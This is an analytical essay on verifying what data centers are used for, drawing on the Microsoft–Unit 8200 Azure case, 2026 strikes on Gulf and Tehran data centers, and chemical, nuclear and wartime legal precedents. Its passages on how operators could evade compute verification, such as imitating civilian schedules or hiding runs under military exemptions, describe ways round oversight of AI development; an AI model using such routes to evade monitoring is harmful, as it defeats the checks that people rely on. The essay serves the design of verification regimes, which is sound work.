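On August 6, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, which summarizes the *Guardian*'s findings, identifies the unit as Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The unit reportedly had a "customised and segregated area" within Azure. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, but it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

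That much data could have arrived without attracting attention. The unit had reportedly been storing calls since 2022. Spread evenly over three years, 11,500 terabytes comes to about 1 Gb/s, which one ordinary Ethernet cable can carry. Someone monitoring the network from outside the site would have seen encrypted uploads that could as easily have been a film studio's archive.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review, with technical help from a consulting firm. In September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Nobody looked at the ministry's stored data, because Microsoft had promised its customers not to access their content in such investigations.

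These records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In terms of the table above, they identified the tenant, the services and the location, but could not directly confirm that the files were phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information the company couldn't access. The evidence about what the job was came from people, and the company's records made it believable by providing context.

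Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services. It gave the ministry a chance to show that it had followed the rules. A company can end a service on partial evidence, as Microsoft did, because it chooses what to sell and to whom. A treaty body would probably need more evidence to accuse a state.

Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, leaves those findings unchanged and lists five sets of improvements. Three cover policies, training and a way for employees to report concerns, anonymously if they wish. Another is a stricter review of national security deals before Microsoft signs them, when a customer has the most reason to explain what it wants. The fifth is a review of how Microsoft oversees security clearances outside the United States, which could matter a lot because a local employee may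 know what a military customer is doing but be legally unable to tell headquarters.

The Decoder criticizes the final report for leaving out staff departures at Microsoft Israel. The Israeli newspaper *Globes* had reported that the chief of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. If *Globes* is right, the subsidiary may have known more about that use than headquarters did.

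Microsoft had a clearer view of the emergency help it gave the Israeli government to rescue hostages after the attacks of October 7, 2023. It approved some requests and refused others. A provider that decides on each request separately can ask what it is for, although it still depends on an honest answer. This would be hard to do with a cloud customer that starts thousands of jobs a day without asking for approval.

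The case also shows that evidence about a tenant can quickly go out of date. The *Guardian* later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after its article, and its sources said Unit 8200 had planned to move it to Amazon. An observer who correctly linked the unit to a Dutch data center in July might have been wrong by autumn.

### What AI developers can see on classified networks

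The developer of a model might know how a military uses it even if the cloud provider doesn't. In 2026, two developers described their own positions very differently.

In February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The Defense Department and other agencies used its model Claude extensively for tasks such as intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation. That identifies the customer and the general kinds of work, but not where the chips are.

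The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing that the company was interfering in how the military used its technology. Anthropic challenged the designation. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into a model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon could test models before deployment.

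OpenAI said its own agreement with the department gave it more control. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and OpenAI would keep its safety systems in place and involve employees with security clearances. Those employees might be able to recognize whether a particular job was military planning or routine paperwork, but they presumably couldn't tell an outside verifier, since revealing classified work is a crime.

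Both companies had reasons to give the accounts they did. Anthropic's case was stronger if it had no means of interfering, and OpenAI was defending a contract that a competitor had refused. Both accounts may still be true, because the two deployments differ. A developer's ability to see how its model is used depends on who runs the model and whose staff are present, so a verifier can't assume that every developer knows what its military customers do.

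The Intercept has reported that Google executives also worried internally that they wouldn't be able to tell how the Israeli military was using their services. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told the publication that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves".

### Disputed claims about particular sites

After the attacks of 2026, these uncertainties affected claims about specific buildings. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the March strikes on Amazon the first documented case of deliberate attacks on commercial data centers in a military operation. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. Just Security's authors couldn't tell whether the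 drone in Bahrain had narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

Iranian state television said Iran attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Taken literally, that would mean Iran wanted to find out what the sites did. The Intercept instead describes the aim as highlighting that role, which would mean Iran believed it already knew the role.

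The public case that the sites had military users is circumstantial. Amazon is one of the Pentagon's cloud contractors. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces identify and prioritize about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. The military was also reportedly using Claude during the campaign, and Just Security's analysis presumes that this use relied on Amazon data centers somewhere. The American storage rule and the military's likely reluctance to put its most sensitive work on foreign commercial servers make American use of these sites less likely. The armed forces of another country in the conflict could also have been tenants. Just Security's analysis found no public information that any military had used these sites.

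Iran's later threats relied even more openly on evidence about companies. On March 11, the Tasnim News Agency listed dozens of facilities in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". Simanjuntak reports that at the end of the month, the Revolutionary Guard declared 18 American companies in the Gulf "legitimate targets" for suspected support of intelligence operations. According to EnterpriseAM's *Dubai property market keeps its head above water in 1Q*, the justification was their defense contracts and ability to process data. The list included Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase. A defense contract may show that a company works for the military, but it is weak evidence that the company's office or data center in Dubai does.

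People disagreed over whether some attacks had happened. In April, the Guard claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, from bne IntelliNews, says nobody could independently verify these claims. Dubai's government called the Oracle claim "fake news", according to Ata and Hilotin in *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*. The Bahrain claim had more support, because SMEX reports that Iranian attacks in March and April did further damage to Amazon's facilities there. In July, the Guard announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, notes that this claim also lacked independent confirmation.

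The evidence about a data center in Tehran is more specific. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that a strike on March 11 hit a site linked to Bank Sepah that held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard and the Iranian army. The strike disrupted soldiers' pay, so the evidence identifies a site, a tenant and a job, which was paying soldiers. The strike also reportedly shut down the bank's online services, at least temporarily.

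There is much less evidence for Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, where an American-Israeli strike hit a data center in early April. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) cites an Iranian agency's report that the center supported the country's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. In Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026), the university's president said it had spent two years training Persian-language models and served hundreds of companies. He believed the attackers wanted to deny Iran the technology. The United States and Israel have said in general terms that their campaign targeted Iran's military capabilities and related infrastructure.

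The university's description of the national AI platform doesn't mention military users, though such a platform could well have them. Al Jazeera obtained satellite images that showed damage to a campus building still visible on June 12, more than two months after the strike. The images confirm that the building was hit, but they don't show who had been using the servers inside.

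## Why hardware measurements do not reveal intent

Even sensors inside the building at Sharif might not have shown what the servers were for. Sometimes a verifier only needs a better instrument, but no measurement of the machines can distinguish two purposes that lead to exactly the same computation on them.

### The argument from identical computations

The argument takes three steps:

1. A sensor responds to what the machines physically do, so the purpose of the work can affect a reading only by changing what they do.
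2. If the machines do the same things at the same times under purposes $A$ and $B$, every possible reading $x$ is equally probable under both.
3. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which a reading multiplies the observer's odds, is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same:

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} = \underbrace{\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}}_{=\,1}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

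An agriculture ministry and an army could rent identical servers and run the same image model on the same satellite photographs of farmland. The model labels every pixel as wheat, bare soil, road, building or vehicle. The ministry counts the wheat pixels to forecast the harvest, while the army looks up the vehicles to choose targets. Hardware measurements can't distinguish these purposes, because the chips load the same weights, multiply the same numbers and write the same file for both tenants, who differ only in how they use the file afterward.

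If 1 in 50 such tenants is an army, an observer who starts at a probability of 2% will still be at 2% after a thousand recordings, because each recording is equally likely whether or not the tenant is an army. Repeated readings are more useful for detecting hidden training, where weak evidence can build up.

Two purposes rarely lead to exactly the same work, so a more general version of the argument is useful. Let $c$ stand for everything the machines do while the observer is watching, including when they do it. Then

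$$P(x\mid A) = \sum_c P(x\mid c)\,P(c\mid A)$$

and likewise for $B$. It follows that

$$\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)} \le \max_c \frac{P(c\mid A)}{P(c\mid B)}$$

A sensor reading can't be stronger evidence of purpose than a complete record of the computation could be. If no pattern of activity is more than three times as likely from an army as from a ministry, even a perfect sensor could raise a 2% probability that the user is an army to only about 6%.

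### Where purposes leave traces

In practice, an army probably wouldn't want the same photographs as an agriculture ministry, or want them analyzed on the same schedule.

| Difference | Crop survey | Targeting | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Whole farming regions | A few places, photographed repeatedly | The images, but hardly in power readings |
| Scale | Large batches | Small batches | Power readings and job logs |
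| Timing | Weekly, in the growing season | All year, soon after each new photograph | Power readings and job logs |
| Customer | An agriculture ministry | An army | Contracts and billing records |
| Destination of the output | A statistics office | A command post | Network addresses, unless an intermediary handles the traffic |

Hardware sensors can detect differences in scale and timing. Suppose 60% of military tenants usually start work within ten minutes of receiving a new photograph, compared with 5% of crop surveyors. Suppose also that 90% of military tenants work through the winter, compared with 30% of surveyors. If these habits are independent within each group, the combination is $12 \times 3 = 36$ times as common among military tenants as among surveyors. Observing both would raise the probability that a tenant is military from 2% to 42%.

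That calculation assumes that every civilian tenant surveys crops. If 3% of all tenants map floods and wildfires, and they work as quickly as the army and are as busy in winter, the probability falls to 26%. The observer therefore needs a fairly complete list of innocent explanations and an idea of how common each is. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because armies don't publish how they use their computers.

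A military tenant could also imitate a civilian schedule, but the resulting delays would make its work less useful. For example, a vehicle's position is of little use for targeting if it arrives a week late.

### Capability, present use and planned use

A data center's purpose can mean what it could do, what it is doing now, or what someone intends to do with it later.

Capability is easier to establish than present or planned use, because it depends on the chips, the links between them and the power supply. A site with enough chips to break the draft treaty's limit has that capability whatever it is doing today. For present use, instruments can partly identify the computation, but usually only documents or witnesses can show whom it serves. Planned use may have no effect on the machines. If one operator intends to start a forbidden training run next month and another doesn't, their sites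 can draw the same power today.

Even present use can be ambiguous. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* flagged a training run that discarded every update just as it flagged runs that kept them. This result is weaker than the argument from identical computations, because trustworthy snapshots of the weights would show whether a run kept its updates. But no snapshot could distinguish a company that intends to sell its new model from one that intends to delete it after a week of tests, because both companies' machines may do exactly the same things until the second company deletes its model.

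### Whether reading the work would settle its purpose

A verifier with more access could read the program, the prompts and the outputs. The code alone wouldn't show why the satellite photographs are being processed, because the ministry and the army use the same model. Code written for a single task can reveal more, such as a program that turns vehicle positions into coordinates for artillery.

Users of a general-purpose model describe the task in the prompt instead of the code. A request for the best time to strike an air-defense radar leaves little doubt about its purpose, but a request to count the trucks in a photograph could come from an army, a customs office or an insurance company, and the answer would be the same for all three.

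Reading prompts also exposes every user's private business. Scher and Thiergart mention automatic classifiers, similar to the filters AI companies use to catch abuse, which could read the requests and pass only suspicious ones to inspectors. But if the requests inspectors are looking for are rare, most of the flagged ones could still be harmless. Suppose a site answers a million requests a day, 100 of them about targeting. A filter that catches 99% of the targeting requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 targeting requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Inspectors would have to read nearly 1,100 requests a day, only 9% of them about targeting.

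Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might check complicated claims without revealing the underlying data. This would greatly reduce the loss of confidentiality, but they say it depends on favorable developments in AI.

Neither approach helps with a use that someone decides on later. The ministry could honestly survey crops in May and give the file to the army in September. Its declaration in May would have been true, and an inspector who read every prompt and output that month would have found nothing wrong. To rule out a later military use, the verifier would have to follow every copy of the file for as long as it existed. Full access to content can therefore be good evidence of what a user wanted at the time, but it can't establish how the result will be used.

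### Chemicals: types and quantities

Other areas of law have faced this problem for decades, because chemicals, nuclear material and factories can all serve peaceful or military ends. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", a condition that inspectors can check.

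Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. They also include military purposes that don't involve using the toxic properties of chemicals as a method of warfare. Whether a use is permitted therefore depends on the kind of use, not on whether the user is an army.

The convention also uses thresholds based on capability. It defines a chemical weapons production facility partly by whether anyone designed, built or used its equipment since 1946 for the final stage of making certain chemicals. These include chemicals with no permitted use above one tonne a year in a member state. Facilities that can make less than one tonne a year are exempt. Capacity normally means the output a plant achieved in test runs under the best conditions, so running a large plant slowly doesn't exempt it. States must submit declarations within 30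 days of the treaty taking effect for them, according to the summary in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

A verifier could similarly check whether the amount of computation fits its claimed purpose. An image of a 500,000-square-kilometer country with 50-centimeter pixels contains 2 trillion pixels. If the image model needs a million operations per pixel, one crop survey takes $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about half an hour on one H100. An operator who claimed to have used 1,000 H100s for a month on a single survey would have had over a million times the computation the survey needed.

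The comparison helps much less when the amount is plausible. Hardly anyone needs large amounts of nerve agent for a peaceful purpose, but many people have peaceful reasons to use large amounts of computation. A military use may also need very little computation. An army that analyzes a few hundred photographs uses far less than the ministry does, so a limit strict enough to stop the army would also stop the crop survey.

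### Nuclear material: a complete account

Nuclear safeguards rely more on bookkeeping. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for agreements with states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so the IAEA can verify that none of it goes to weapons.

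Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, so IAEA safeguards agreements aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown" (*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the full passage). Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that, because of the words "purposes unknown", the agency does not have to meet an unrealistic standard of proof. If the IAEA can't verify that no material has been diverted, its board may report the state to the UN Security Council.

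An unexplained gap doesn't automatically prove guilt. Carlson argues that the evidence must show that diversion is more likely than not, and that the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation from the state. The state's obligation not to divert nuclear material covers undeclared material too, since a state could otherwise escape it by declaring nothing. Carlson also finds it surprising that, after decades of inspections and six states reported for non-compliance, there is still no accepted definition of "diversion". An AI agreement that left "training" or "military use" undefined could have the same problem.

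In a data center, the equivalent of missing nuclear material would be chip-hours that the operator can't explain. An agreement could let the verifier report an operator for failing to account for them, without first proving that they went into a forbidden run. This may be the most useful idea to borrow from nuclear safeguards, because it makes the operator responsible for keeping good records.

Inspectors can weigh nuclear material again after an inspection, but they cannot measure an hour of computing after it ends unless something recorded it at the time. Digital results are also easy to copy. If a civilian laboratory gives plutonium to a weapons program, its stock shrinks, but if it gives away a trained model, it keeps the original and inspectors would find nothing missing.

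Carlson explains that a state may withdraw nuclear material from ordinary safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion. It must inform the IAEA and agree on how safeguards will resume afterward. A state could similarly withdraw a data center for secret military work and return it a year later. Inspectors could count the returned chips, but the count wouldn't show what the chips had computed in the meantime.

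### War: a presumption in case of doubt

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, allows attacks only on military objectives. An object can become one through its "nature, location, purpose or use". In *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current Jus In Bello*, the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein cites the Red Cross commentary to distinguish the last two terms. "Use" is an object's present function, and "purpose" is its intended future use. An object can therefore qualify through its present or planned use, but the mere capability to support an army is not enough.

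Dinstein insists that judgments about purpose must be based on the enemy's known intentions and not on a worst-case guess. If intelligence shows that the enemy plans to store munitions in a school, the school doesn't become a target until the munitions arrive. The Germans had not used the abbey of Monte Cassino as an observation point, but Allied forces bombed it in 1944, partly because they assumed that no army would leave such a good position unused.

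If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. The treaty's examples of such objects are a place of worship, a house and a school. Dinstein points out that the treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is necessary, and that the doubt has to exist in the attacker's mind. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, but it also judges the evidence itself.

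It is debatable how much this presumption protects a commercial data center. Dinstein doubts that anyone can reliably separate civilian from military industry in wartime, since an observer may not know whether a textile factory makes uniforms or ordinary clothes. He adds that almost any computer hardware or software could become central to a war effort, and he opposes automatically ruling out industrial plants as targets. But his rule about known intentions supports protecting a particular site if the only evidence against it is that its chips could help an army, because that evidence doesn't show a plan to use them that way.

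Switching a data center to military work is much harder to notice than moving munitions into a school. A military tenant can start using a civilian data center by logging in, and may leave an hour later. Evidence that was accurate when the attacker collected it may therefore be wrong by the time of the attack.

Nuclear safeguards and the law of war treat missing evidence in nearly opposite ways. The IAEA may report a state because it can't verify that no nuclear material was diverted, but an attacker who is unsure whether a school is being used for military purposes must presume that it is civilian. The difference makes sense because a wrong report leads to diplomatic trouble and further investigation, while a wrong attack can kill people. Unexplained computing could reasonably trigger an inspection under an AI agreement, but it wouldn't justify a missile strike.

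### Restricting what a verifier can observe

The simplest option for rule makers is to leave purpose out of the rule. They could limit the size of training runs, restrict the connections between groups of chips, or forbid certain sites from changing model weights. The verifier doesn't have to guess at motives, because the observable conduct is the violation. Operators also know in advance what they may do, and the same rule applies to all of them, whether they are a hospital or an army.

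Such rules will catch some harmless work and miss some harmful work. Scher and Thiergart chose the size of a training run for their analysis partly because experts don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule. They say size is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and better training methods can make an old limit too high. A limit on training also doesn't stop an army from using a finished model to choose targets.

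Rule makers can also restrict what the hardware is able to do. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that would need early development. If such chips worked as intended, a site equipped only with them couldn't train a model, whatever its owner planned. The site could still generate rollouts for training elsewhere. States would also have to replace or separately monitor the general-purpose chips they already own.

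### Requiring declarations

Kimpson suggests instead requiring operators to declare every job. A declaration could name the model, the customer and the recipient of the output. The verifier can check parts of it with measurements, reruns and records. Employees can also compare the declaration with what they know, so a false one creates risks for the operator that saying nothing would not.

Any entry for purpose is a weak point, because "crop survey" may be a lie that fits every measurement, or it may be true in May and outdated by September. It would be better to ask for facts that someone could later contradict, such as who received the file, and to require a new declaration before anyone reuses it for another purpose. The handover to the army would then at least be a violation that a witness or document could expose.

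Declarations also place a heavy burden on ordinary users, and armies will refuse to describe secret work. An exemption for military jobs, modeled on the one for nuclear submarines, might persuade states to sign the agreement. But a state could then hide a forbidden training run by declaring it military, unless some limit on size or capability still applied to exempt jobs.

### Separating facilities

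A third option is to put military and civilian work at separate sites. Inspectors could then check tenants and network connections at the civilian sites without reading every job, and each site's declared status would apply to all its work. Separation could also protect civilians in wartime. Additional Protocol I already requires states to avoid, as far as they can, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas.

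Separate military and civilian data centers cost more because neither can use the other's spare capacity, and a small country may not be able to afford them. A clearly marked military data center is also easier for an enemy to find, so governments may prefer to spread military work over many commercial sites, although this puts civilian users at greater risk.

The separation of military and civilian computing is also easy to undo. In September 1914, French authorities requisitioned Paris taxis to carry troops to the front, and Dinstein cites the taxis as civilian objects that became military objectives through use. A cloud company could reassign its servers without any movement visible from outside. The verifier would still need billing records and witnesses to show that a civilian site had no military tenants, and the separation would protect people only if an enemy believed that evidence.

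For limits on training, restricting observable conduct seems best, with declarations to explain any computing that inspectors can't classify from measurements. Separate sites are more useful for keeping military work away from civilians, because any limit on conduct would apply equally to an army and a civilian ministry that both process photographs. Rule makers can still ban a purpose that no inspector can measure, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If a leaked order or a witness later reveals what a computation was for, the ban gives other states legal grounds to act.
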